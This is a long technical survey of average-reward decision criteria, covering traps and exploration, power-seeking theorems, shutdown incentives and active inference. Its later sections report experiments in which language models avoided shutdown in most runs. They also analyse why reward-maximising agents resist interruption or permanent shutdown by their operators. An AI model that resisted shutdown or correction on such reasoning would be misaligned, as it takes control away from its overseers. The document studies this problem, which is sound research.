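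These tie-breakers depend on exact equality, which is a problem for an agent that must learn the rewards from noisy data. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example in which one policy averages 2 and another averages 2 + θ, where θ is unknown and close to 0. The first policy also has a one-off advantage, so it is bias-optimal if θ is exactly 0, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive. No finite amount of data can establish that θ is exactly 0. Boone and Tuynman construct an algorithm that treats nearly equal policies as tied and tightens its tolerance over time, so that its probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to 0. In a communicating MDP, however, a learner can stop with a guarantee only if exactly one policy has an average and a bias that satisfy the optimality equation.

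### Endless postponement

Suppose an agent can prepare for n steps, earning nothing, and then earn 1 − 1/n at every step forever. Ten steps of preparation lead to an average of 0.9, and a hundred lead to 0.99. One more step of preparation always raises the long-run average the agent can reach, and the reward missed during that step doesn't lower it, so the agent may prepare forever and earn 0, as with Hutter's growing prize.

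The slides from IISc use an example of this kind to show that an optimal policy need not exist. Policies can achieve averages arbitrarily close to 1, but none reaches 1. A designer can avoid this problem by accepting a policy whose average is within, say, 0.001 of 1, and 1,000 steps of preparation are enough to achieve that. The tie-breaking criteria don't help, because they choose among policies with the highest average, and this example has no such policy.

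The trouble arises because the agent has to stop preparing before it can earn anything. In another example from the slides, the agent at level i can either earn 1 − 1/i and stay at that level, or earn 0 and move up to level i + 1. If it stays for i steps at each level before moving up, the steps that earn nothing become a smaller and smaller share of the total, and the average converges to 1. To do this, the agent has to count its steps at each level, and the counts keep getting longer. A policy that considers only the present level either settles at some level or climbs forever and earns nothing, so its average is always below 1.

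*Exploration Unbound* (2024) describes a similar problem for an agent that learns a code one digit at a time. After finding some digits, the agent can either use them or accept a loss of reward to search for the next. Any policy that eventually stops exploring would do better by finding more digits first, so no such policy is optimal under a version of the overtaking criterion.

In a finite MDP, some policy achieves the best average. Each length of preparation needs its own state, so with only N such states the agent does best by preparing for N steps and earning 1 − 1/N. More generally, a finite MDP has finitely many policies that fix one action for each state, and the best of these does as well as any policy with memory. The agent may still postpone a one-off prize, as in the example with states x and z, because the average is 0 whether it collects the prize now, in a million steps or never.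 Bias optimality rules out never collecting it, and Blackwell optimality also rules out delay.

With infinitely many states, a Blackwell-optimal policy can fail to have the best long-run average, even when all rewards are bounded. Flynn (1974) gives an example in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*.

### A credit that must never run out

All the tie-breaking criteria choose C over A, so a designer who wants to rule out C has to limit the loss itself. One way is to use an energy objective, which gives the agent some initial credit, like the charge in a battery, and requires that the credit plus all rewards so far never fall below zero. B needs a credit of 1,000 and C needs 1,000,000, so a credit of 10,000 allows B and rules out C. To also require an average of at least 1, the designer can subtract 1 from every reward before adding it to the total.

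An energy objective is stricter than a requirement that the long-run average be at least 0. If a credit of c never runs out, the average after n steps is at least −c/n, which goes to 0 as n grows. But a run can have a long-run average of 0 and still use up any finite credit, for example if the agent loses 1 at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on, and earns 0 at all other steps.

However, Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) explain in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* that the two requirements are equivalent in finite two-player games. A player who can guarantee an average of at least 0 against every opponent can also satisfy the energy objective with some finite credit, because the player can use a memoryless strategy. Once that strategy is fixed, the opponent cannot force a cycle with a negative total, since repeating it forever would make the average negative. The running total can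 therefore fall only along a stretch that visits no state twice, so the necessary credit is at most the number of states times the largest loss in one step.

This equivalence fails when events are random. A run that uses up the credit does so after finitely many steps, and those steps have a positive probability. An agent that must satisfy the energy objective with probability 1 therefore has to plan as if an adversary controlled every random event. Suppose the pump operator who always repairs has to average at least 1. By chance, the pump may wear out after every step of use for a stretch, as in the adversarial run described earlier. Each repair then leaves the total 1 further behind, and a long enough stretch exhausts any credit.

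Requiring a credit to last with probability 1 can be needlessly strict. Suppose a bet wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise. An agent that bets forever averages 0.2 per bet, but it could overdraw any finite credit. The probability of ever overdrawing a credit of 10 is only about 1.2%, and for a credit of 50 it is about one in a billion.

The stricter requirement is also harder to check. For a finite MDP, algorithms can decide in polynomial time whether an average is achievable, so the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. For energy objectives, Chatterjee and Doyen place the decision problem in NP ∩ coNP, where both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that are easy to check but may be hard to find. The problem is at least as hard as solving certain games for which nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm when they wrote.

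An agent can need less memory with an energy objective than with an average objective. Suppose it must also keep visiting a certain state, each visit loses 1, and all other steps earn 0. It can keep its average at 0 only by making the visits rarer and rarer, which takes unlimited memory. With an energy objective, it would have to earn enough between visits to offset the losses. Chatterjee and Doyen show that when an energy objective is combined with a requirement like this, the agent never needs more memory values than twice the number of states times the largest reward or loss. With 100 states and rewards up to 1,000, that is 200,000 values.

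### Averages over a sliding window

An energy objective limits the size of a loss, and a window objective limits how long the agent may take to recover from it. *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (2013) introduced window objectives for games. The designer chooses a threshold and a maximum window length. At every step of the run, the average measured from that step onward must reach the threshold within the maximum window length.

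Gaba distinguishes two versions of the requirement. The direct version applies from the first step, so it can rule out C. The prefix-independent version applies only from some later point onwards, so it doesn't restrict an opening loss, and both B and C meet it.

| Limit on the run | Smallest value that allows B | Smallest value that allows C |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, total never below zero | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
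| Credit, after subtracting 1 from each reward | 1,001 | 1,000,001 |
| Direct window, threshold 0.9 | 10,010 steps | about 9.1 million steps |
| Direct window, threshold 1 | no window is long enough | about 100 million steps |

The last row shows that a threshold equal to the long-run average can be too strict. B earns exactly 1 after its loss, so it never makes up the shortfall. Even slightly lower thresholds may need long windows. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an example where a threshold of −ε needs a window of 1/ε steps, so a threshold of −0.01 needs 100 steps.

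To meet a window objective, the agent must track how far behind it is and how many steps it has left to recover. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (2019) reports that in two-player games, the computing time for a fixed window is polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the window. Because the time depends on the length itself, not the number of digits in it, a window of 9 million steps takes a lot of computation. A designer can instead require only that some window length works, but this problem is as hard as deciding who can guarantee a given average in a two-player game. *Expected Window Mean-Payoff* (2018) finds that maximising the expected value of this unlimited version is at least that hard in MDPs, but computing it takes polynomial time when the agent has no choices to make.

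### Limits on variance and total cost

Limiting the variance of the long-run average does not rule out policies like C. *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) studies policies that must keep both the expected average and its variance within bounds. This variance measures how much the long-run average differs between runs. In the earlier file server example, where one user in five gets 2,000 kB per second and the rest get 20, the standard deviation is 792 kB per second. But every run of C has the same average, so its variance is 0.

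The paper also considers a local variance, which measures how far the reward at each step lies from the run's own average. For the pump operator who always repairs, it is 7.84, because the rewards keep switching between 4 and −3. For C, it is again 0, because a single squared deviation, however large, disappears when averaged over an endless run. Limits on variance therefore help against unequal outcomes or recurring swings but have no effect on a one-time loss. To bound the variance between runs, the paper's approximation algorithm tries a grid of candidate values and solves a system of constraints for each, so a finer grid takes more computation.

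A designer can also track some losses separately and limit their total. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2020) gives a small model in which one policy has a long-run average of 4 and an expected total loss of 2, while another averages 3 and loses nothing. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected average of 3.5 and an expected loss of 1. The paper's method finds the best available trade-offs by repeatedly maximising weighted sums of the two objectives. In its experiments, the method was faster than an existing linear-programming tool for problems with several long-run averages, although linear programming has a polynomial time bound in theory.

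But the limit applies to the expected loss, so individual runs can exceed it. In their first policy, the agent loses 1 per attempt and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so the loss exceeds 5 in about one run in 32. The problem is much worse with A and C. If the designer limits the expected opening loss to 10,000, the agent can choose C with probability 1/100 and A otherwise. This raises its expected average to 1.0001, but one run in a hundred still begins with a loss of 1,000,000. An energy objective with a credit of 10,000 would rule out this policy.

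## Irreversible steps: traps, exploration and shutdown

Ignoring finite losses is harmless only where the agent can return to every state it leaves, as in a communicating MDP. Many real mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. A set of states that an agent can enter but never leave is called a trap.

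Suppose a machine earns 1 per step on its usual setting. A second, untested setting also earns 1, but each step on it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrecking the machine, which then earns 0 forever, whatever the operator does. If the operator tries the second setting once, the expected long-run average falls from 1 to 0.999, though on any single run the average is 1 or 0. If the operator could repair a wrecked machine for 1,000,000, the same try would not lower the long-run average.

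An operator who keeps trying the second setting at a steady rate will wreck the machine with probability 1, just as overdrive wrecked the pump. Exploring less and less often may not help. Suppose the operator tries the setting at step t with probability 1/t. The share of steps spent exploring goes to 0, so exploration wouldn't lower the long-run average if every mistake were reversible. But the expected number of tries is infinite, and the machine still breaks with probability 1, usually so late that about 98.6% of machines would survive a test of a million steps. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the operator makes only about 1.6 tries in total on average, and the machine has a 99.8% chance of lasting forever, but the operator learns very little.

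An operator who knows the odds is more careful when maximising a long-run average than when maximising discounted reward. Suppose the first use of the second setting brings a bonus of 1. With γ = 0.99, the rest of the machine's life is worth 99, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing it reduces the expected total by about 0.1, and an agent that maximises discounted reward takes the bonus. An agent that maximises the long-run average refuses a bonus of any finite size. The danger in this example therefore comes from having to learn, since the long-run average gives a trap more weight than discounting does.

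### When nobody knows which way is safe

In a problem that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which until it has taken one, and then it can't switch. Let the two rewards be 1 and 0. An agent that picks the first action with probability p has an expected average reward of p if that action leads to the high reward and 1 − p if it leads to the low one, so no method of choosing can guarantee an expected average above 1/2.

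Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that agents can recover from any error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that trial and error works only where catastrophe is impossible. Plaut and colleagues list two alternatives: giving the agent enough knowledge in advance or letting it ask for help. Another response is to lower the standard and judge the agent only by what it could still achieve from its present position.

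### Agents that have to try everything

Asymptotic optimality is a standard of this lenient kind. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study what it implies for an agent that might face any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are discounted sums scaled, as in Hutter's theorem, to lie in the same range. At each step, let

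gap = best value achievable from the present history − value of the agent's policy from there.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its gap goes to 0 with probability 1 in every such environment. Weak asymptotic optimality only requires the long-run average of the gap to be 0. If one lever gives a reward two times in three and another one time in three, a strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the better lever must approach 1. A weakly optimal agent may keep deliberately pulling the worse lever, as long as the share of steps on which it does so goes to 0.

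Both definitions use discounted values but, like the long-run average, do not count performance over any finite opening period. They also do not penalise an agent for entering a trap, because once it is there, even the best available policy does no better than the agent, so the gap is 0.

Cohen and colleagues prove that even this standard is dangerous to meet. They make a "No Heaven" assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, so it cannot secure nearly maximal reward forever. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, followed for a fixed number of steps, would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability ε. The theorem is slightly weaker for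 weakly optimal agents, because an event then counts as accessible only if the situation recurs in a positive share of all steps.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or ends up without recurring opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent acting freely in the real world would normally have such opportunities. The term fits a robot better than a chess program, because a chess program never had opportunities to destroy itself.

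The proof starts from an agent that tries some course of action only n times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent tries that course of action again, after which every reward is 1 forever. The agent never does, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. In the second environment, the best achievable value is 1 whenever the opportunity recurs, but the agent's value stays below 1, so the gap does not go to 0. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of them destroys the agent with probability ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, which goes to 0 as k grows.

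The same construction works for an agent that must achieve the best long-run average still available in every computable environment. Such an agent also cannot ignore the possibility that the next try leads to an average of 1.

The theorem's main weakness as a prediction about real agents is that it requires success in every computable environment. A designer who is willing to rule out environments in which the thousandth jump off a cliff brings a large reward does not need an agent that keeps jumping. Cohen and colleagues mention AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward given prior probabilities for all computable environments. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. They illustrate this with a simplified agent that can take a safe reward of 1/2 or test an action that gives a reward of 1 from some unknown date onwards and 0 before it. The agent starts with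 a probability of 1/2 that the date never comes. With γ = 0.9, testing once at the start is worth at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for never testing. After a failed test at step 100, the probability that the action will ever give a reward has fallen to 1/103, and another test is no longer worth the lost reward.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It assigns probabilities to possible environments and mentor policies, and updates them as it learns. At each step, the probability that it lets the mentor choose the action rises with the information it expects to gain from doing so. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

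The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to 0, because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. Mentee's value also eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof requires a bounded effective horizon, which geometric discounting provides and a pure long-run average does not. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but Mentee may still enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

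Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

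Plaut and colleagues hold their agent to a stricter standard. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have received from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap at the start keeps falling further behind. They prove that the expected shortfall per step can go to 0 while the share of steps at which the agent asks for help also goes to 0, even with infinitely many states. The agent must be able to transfer what it learns between similar states, and learning can be very slow. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on the shortfall per step after T steps shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n + 2)). With n = 10, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

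Plaut and colleagues cite a result by Kosoy (2019) showing that, with finitely many states, the agent can outdo a poor mentor. Its average shortfall from the best policy goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Without a mentor, the agent can sometimes protect itself by declining to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies an agent that can always abstain for a reward of 0. Plaut proves that if everything the agent encounters is too unfamiliar, it has no safe way to learn when acting would earn more than abstaining.

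### The pattern an average-maximising agent ends in

Traps affect an agent's choices even when it knows its environment perfectly and so does not need to explore. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines where such an agent ends up if it maximises the long-run average. Early rewards don't affect this average, so only the share of time the agent spends in each state it keeps visiting matters. The paper calls each possible list of these shares a recurrent state distribution. The agent picks the distribution with the highest average reward among those it can reach.

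Suppose an agent in a corridor must enter room A, enter room B or switch itself off, and can never reverse its choice. The corridor, A, B and "off" each have a different reward. The corridor's reward doesn't affect the long-run average because the agent spends only one step there, so the agent chooses whichever of the other three has the highest reward. Of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards, 8 lead the agent to switch itself off and 16 lead it to enter a room.

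Turner and colleagues say a result holds for "most reward functions" if, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the result as oppose it. The proof pairs up these rearrangements by swapping the rewards of "off" and room A. The swap turns every rearrangement in which "off" is best into one in which A is best, so "off" cannot be best more often than A. With 100 rooms and distinct rewards, "off" would be best in one of every 101 rearrangements.

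Their general theorem compares two sets of patterns, D and D′, and has two symmetry conditions:

- Exchanging some pairs of states turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D.
- No state that appears in D or D′ also appears in any other pattern that could be the single best one for some reward function.

For most reward functions, the best pattern is then in D rather than D′. In the case of shutdown, D′ contains only "off forever" and D contains every other pattern. The second condition holds because no patterns are left over, and the first needs only one other state in which the agent could stay forever. With at least two such states, the tendency no longer holds equally for D and D′.

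The conditions are much harder to meet with discounting, because the timing of every visit then matters and the exchange has to match whole sequences of visits. Turner and colleagues also warn that the theorem is about where agents end up, so a robot may well idle in the middle of a room for a while even if it is unlikely to stay there forever. But the robot cannot leave shutdown, so to end up anywhere else it must never enter it.

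### What counting reward functions can predict

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

Krakovna and Kramár (2023) tried to extend the argument to trained agents. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they assume that reward functions that fit the training equally well are equally likely to be what the agent learned. In a new situation with states that never came up in training, swapping the rewards of "off" and a state the agent can keep returning to would then give an equally likely reward function, and for γ close enough to 1 the swap makes shutdown a mistake. Thorstad replies that training does constrain behaviour in new situations. Somebody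 who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not be equally likely to steal or leave an albino one. The objection is serious because language models do apply what they learn to new cases, though imperfectly. The extension no longer assumes that agents are optimal, but its assumption that these reward functions are equally likely is no easier to defend.

A result about "most reward functions" may not apply to the ones that designers write or training produces. Turner and colleagues grant that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. Thorstad (2026) criticises the counting argument itself in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the only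 alternatives are two rooms, counting suggests that the agent will choose Dreamland in 98% of cases. Designers could then solve the problem just by adding states. But if the agent would see all of Dreamland as much the same as being off, the number of states was never good evidence of what it would choose.

Thorstad directs this objection at the discounted theorems, but it applies equally to the long-run average. It is a convincing objection to reading the counts as probabilities. But a particular reward function can be analysed without counting. If the agent earns 0 per step when off and could average more than 0 when on, every policy that maximises the average avoids permanent shutdown. A reward for each completed task is one example.

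*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising expected discounted reward also resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth strictly more than shutting down. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, continuing is worth 100, so a single reward of more than 100 for shutting down makes the agent switch itself off. No single reward would make an agent that maximises the average do this. The designer would have to keep giving it a reward of at least 1 per step while it was off, and if that reward were more than 1, the agent would try to get itself shut down.

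Thornley (2024) proves a more general version of this dilemma, which Thorstad sets out in the paper on shutdown. An agent whose preferences satisfy six assumptions tries to stop its off button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without shutdown, and presses the button itself if it prefers the outcome with shutdown. Cullen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In small grid worlds, the agents learned to choose almost at random between the available lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each. Thorstad objects that such an agent is as likely to choose a short run as a long one, even if the long run would let it do far more good.

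Recent evidence on whether trained systems resist shutdown is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions also explained how to comply. Behaviour that depends so much on wording looks more like confusion about which instruction comes first than a stable goal of staying on. None of these models was maximising a long-run average over an endless run, so the experiments provide little evidence about an agent that is.

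*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses finite decision trees instead of MDPs. It concludes that arguments of this kind often fail to predict what an agent will do, because the agent's options may not differ clearly in power. It also concludes that they predict more if the agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

### A pause costs nothing, a shutdown costs everything

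An agent has much less reason to resist a temporary interruption if its objective is a long-run average. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it is on and 0 while it is off. The table shows how much it would lose from various interruptions starting now.

| Interruption | Loss with γ = 0.99, out of 100 | Loss in long-run average, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of 100 steps | 63.4 | 0 |
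| Pause of 1,000 steps | 99.996 | 0 |
| Permanent shutdown | 100 | 1 |
| Pause of 100 steps with a 1-in-1,000 chance of never ending | 63.4 | 0.001 |
| One step off in every ten, forever | about 10 | 0.1 |

The discounted agent has almost as much reason to resist a pause of 1,000 steps as a permanent shutdown. For the agent with a long-run average objective, a finite pause, however long, doesn't change the average. Allowing the pause doesn't raise the average either, so some of the agent's best policies obstruct it. A designer who breaks such ties by bias makes matters worse, because a pause of 100 steps lowers the bias by 100, and the agent then resists whenever resisting would lower the bias by less than that.

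Regular pauses, however, lower the long-run average because they take up a fixed share of the agent's time. A pause that might not end also lowers the expected average, even if the chance of never restarting is one in a million, and the agent would give up any finite amount of reward to avoid that risk. Whether it accepts an interruption therefore depends on whether it believes its operators will switch it on again. If the off state gives it a fixed chance of restarting each day, however small, it will restart with probability 1, and a single shutdown does not lower its long-run average. But operators who have found an agent to be dangerous will not want to give it that chance, and an agent that foresees this has a strong reason to resist them.

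## Active inference: average prediction error as the objective

The agents described so far collect rewards. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, instead explains behaviour as keeping the average error in an agent's own predictions low. It treats perception and action as two ways to make predictions match sensations. The brain can revise a prediction that has failed, or move the body until the prediction comes true. According to the theory, when somebody lifts a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm lifting a cup, and reflexes contract the muscles until those sensations arrive.

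Active inference derives from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed. A living thing survives only in a narrow range of conditions, such as a body temperature near 37 °C for a human. Friston proposed that organisms stay within that range by having a model of their world and keeping their sensations unsurprising under that model, on average, over an unlimited time. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, separates active inference from the principle, so an engineer can study how an agent should infer its future sensations without accepting the principle.

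### Surprise and its long-run average

The surprise of an observation is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. The term does not imply any feeling. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits. An observation with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, one with probability 1/32 has 5 bits, and one with probability 1 has 0 bits.

Take the pump operator who always repairs, so that the pump is good 80% of the time and worn 20% of the time. Suppose a model gives these same probabilities at every step. A good pump then carries 0.32 bits of surprise and a worn one 2.32 bits, and the long-run average is

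0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

This is the entropy of the two shares. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) defines the entropy of a distribution as its average surprise, and the two agree here because the model's probabilities match the data. A model that gave each state a probability of 1/2 would average 1 bit. The extra 0.28 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from the true distribution. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. In general,

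average surprise = entropy of the data + divergence between the data and the model.

The usual name for this total is cross-entropy.

A model that remembers the last state can do better. After a good state it expects wear with probability 1/4, which gives an average surprise of 0.81 bits, and after a worn state it is certain of a repair. Over the long run it averages 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65 bits. Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Deriving time-averaged active inference from control principles*, define average surprise for the whole sequence of observations, which gives credit for this kind of memory:

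average surprise = limit of −(1/T) × log p(o₁, …, o_T) as T grows.

No model can achieve an average surprise below 0.65 bits while the operator keeps repairing the pump. If the operator stops repairing it, the pump eventually wears out for good, every later observation is certain, and the average surprise falls to 0.

### Free energy as an upper bound

An agent usually cannot observe the state of its world directly. Suppose the operator can only feel whether the pump vibrates, which a worn pump does with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1. Before touching the pump, the operator assigns probability 0.2 to it being worn. The probability of vibration is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the surprise of feeling a vibration is 1.94 bits.

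That sum has one term for each hidden state. A world with 40 yes-or-no features has about a trillion states, and Kenny notes that for a brain the calculation is out of the question. Variational free energy replaces it with something easier. The agent adopts a belief q(s), a probability distribution over hidden states that is simple enough to work with, and computes

F = expected value, under q, of log q(s) − log p(o, s).

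The model supplies p(o, s) as the probability of the state times the probability of the observation in that state. Because p(o, s) also equals p(o) × p(s | o), the formula becomes

F = −log p(o) + divergence of q(s) from p(s | o).

The first term is the surprise, and the second cannot be negative. Free energy, F, is therefore never below the surprise, and it equals the surprise when the belief is correct. If the operator feels the vibration and believes that the pump is equally likely to be good or worn, F is 2.06 bits. The correct belief is that the pump is worn with probability 0.69, and adopting it lowers F to the surprise, 1.94 bits. Improving the belief brings F closer to the surprise, while acting can change the surprise itself.

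*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues) splits free energy differently, as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the new belief from the old one, and accuracy is the expected log-probability of the observation under the new belief.

### A reference model

A model that predicts well does not tell the agent what to aim for. Sennesh and colleagues therefore use three separate probability distributions:

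- The generative model p describes how states, actions and observations follow one another.
- The recognition model q contains the agent's current beliefs about what it can't observe.
- The reference model R describes what the agent should experience.

The example from Sennesh and colleagues has several levels that change at different speeds, and the higher levels set the reference for the lower ones. For instance, a slow level could represent the time of day and set a lower reference for body temperature at night. Many versions of active inference instead use fixed preferences, like a thermostat with one setting. Sennesh and colleagues leave open whether somebody specifies the reference model in advance or the agent learns it.

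The first part of their objective is the long-run average of the cross-entropy between the agent's beliefs and the reference model:

limit of (1/T) × sum over t of the expected value, under q, of −log R(s_t).

As with rewards, a finite stretch of surprising states at the start has no effect on this limit, unless one of those states has probability 0 under R. Such a state has infinite surprise, so a single visit makes the average infinite. If the agent takes the expectation before the limit, any nonzero chance of a visit does the same. If R gives the state a probability of one in a billion, a single visit adds only about 30 bits of surprise, which doesn't change the long-run average. The designer of a reference model can therefore rule out a one-off disaster only by giving it probability 0, which treats it as infinitely bad.

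The second part is the free energy, which keeps the agent's beliefs in line with its observations. The combined free energy at step t is

J_t = expected value of −log R(s_t) + expected value of −log p(o_t | s_t) + divergence of q(s_t) from p(s_t | s_{t−1}).

The last two terms are the negated accuracy and the complexity from the previous section, so their sum is F. On average, J_t is at least as large as the sum of the reference surprise and the sensory surprise, so an agent that lowers J_t lowers an upper bound on that sum. Sennesh and colleagues weight the two surprises equally, but the inequality does not require this.

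### Mean-centred surprise and the Bellman equation

The agent aims to minimise the long-run average of J_t, written J̄. It estimates J̄ as an expectation under its own generative model, starting from its present situation. The objective is therefore the expected average rather than the average in every individual run, and a faulty model leads to a faulty estimate.

Next, Sennesh and colleagues subtract the average from each step to get the mean-centred surprise:

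h_t = J_t − J̄.

It is positive when a step is worse than average. Its sum over future steps, the surprise-to-go, is the counterpart of bias, with high values bad instead of good. The best surprise-to-go H satisfies

H(s_t) = h_t + minimum over actions of the expected value of H(s_{t+1}).

This is the average-reward optimality equation with costs in place of rewards, for worlds where the best average is the same from every state.

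Sennesh and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent has a fixed list of actions, because animals have to learn what they can do and constantly correct noisy movements. In the revised equation, the agent chooses the probabilities of the next states directly. The best choice is to multiply each state's probability under the generative model by 2 to the power −H, where H is the state's surprise-to-go in bits, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If two next states are equally likely under the model and have a surprise-to-go of 1 bit and 3 bits, the multipliers are 1/2 and 1/8, and the new probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The formula assumes that the agent can bring about these probabilities. An arm with good feedback may come close, but the pump's operator cannot make wear less likely.

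The paper contains no experiment or simulation. As evidence, Sennesh and colleagues cite work in neuroscience and ecology in which animals appear to maximise rewards minus costs per unit of time. These findings support averaging over time as the way to combine steps, but they provide much less evidence about whether animals average surprise or something else, because the studies measure rewards and costs.

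Sennesh and colleagues also point out that the free energy principle concerns an average over infinite time, whereas most software for active inference uses a finite horizon or exponential discounting. One reason is that, when they wrote, algorithms for the average criterion were still a research topic, with no standard method.

### Ten bad steps before a lasting improvement

The mismatch can change what an agent does. Suppose an animal can stay in a mediocre valley or cross a cold mountain pass to a better one. Crossing (option X) produces 5 bits of surprise per step for 10 steps and 1 bit per step afterwards. Staying (option Y) produces 2 bits per step forever.

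After n steps, with n at least 10, X's total surprise is 50 + (n − 10) = n + 40 bits and Y's is 2n bits. The totals are equal at 40 steps, and X's is lower from then on. X's long-run average is 1 bit per step, compared with 2 for Y. The 10 steps of the crossing do not affect X's average, but they do add to its mean-centred surprise, which is 4 bits for each of those steps and 0 afterwards, or 40 bits in all.

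For a discounting agent, X costs 3 bits more than Y for 10 steps and 1 bit less at every later step. The discounted difference is

[3(1 − γ¹⁰) − γ¹⁰]/(1 − γ) = (3 − 4γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ).

The agent prefers X only if this is negative, so γ¹⁰ must exceed 3/4, which means γ must exceed about 0.972. With γ = 0.95, the discounted total is about 52 bits for X and 40 for Y, and the agent stays where it is forever. If the crossing took 100 steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.997, and an agent with a finite horizon would have to look more than 400 steps ahead. The average criterion favours X whether the crossing takes 10 steps or 100.

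### Reward as log-probability, and what remains

None of this depends on the costs being surprises. If the reward for a state is log R(s), minimising average reference surprise is the same as maximising average reward. Sennesh and colleagues acknowledge that their reference cost equals the negative of a reward function from earlier reinforcement learning work and can represent any control objective.

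The translation also works in the other direction, from rewards to reference probabilities. In the pump problem, the rewards are 4 for running a good pump, 1 for running a worn one and −3 for a repair. If each situation has a reference probability proportional to 2 to the power of its reward, the probabilities are about 0.883, 0.110 and 0.007, and the surprise in bits is 4.18 minus the reward. Always repairing then has an average reference surprise of 4.18 − 2.6 = 1.58 bits, and never repairing has an average of 3.18 bits. The gap of 1.6 is the same as the gap in average reward.

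Only the free energy remains in the objective. If the operator can see the pump's state, the operator's beliefs are exact and free energy equals sensory surprise, which is 0.65 bits per step with repairs and 0 without them.

| Policy and rewards | Reference surprise | Free energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 1.58 | 0.65 | 2.23 |
| Never repair | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
| Always repair, rewards divided by 4 | 1.27 | 0.65 | 1.92 |
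| Never repair, rewards divided by 4 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Dividing every reward by 4 makes no difference to an agent that maximises average reward. Here it reverses the operator's decision, because the operator now gains more from a predictable pump than from a good one. The scale of the rewards determines how much reaching the goal counts relative to predicting what happens, and whoever writes the reference model has to choose that scale.

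### When active inference maximises reward

Most active inference agents do not minimise the average described above. They choose actions by expected free energy, which estimates how a future course of action will turn out. In an MDP whose states the agent can see, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define it as the divergence of the predicted states from a preferred distribution C. This equals

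expected surprise under C − entropy of the predicted states.

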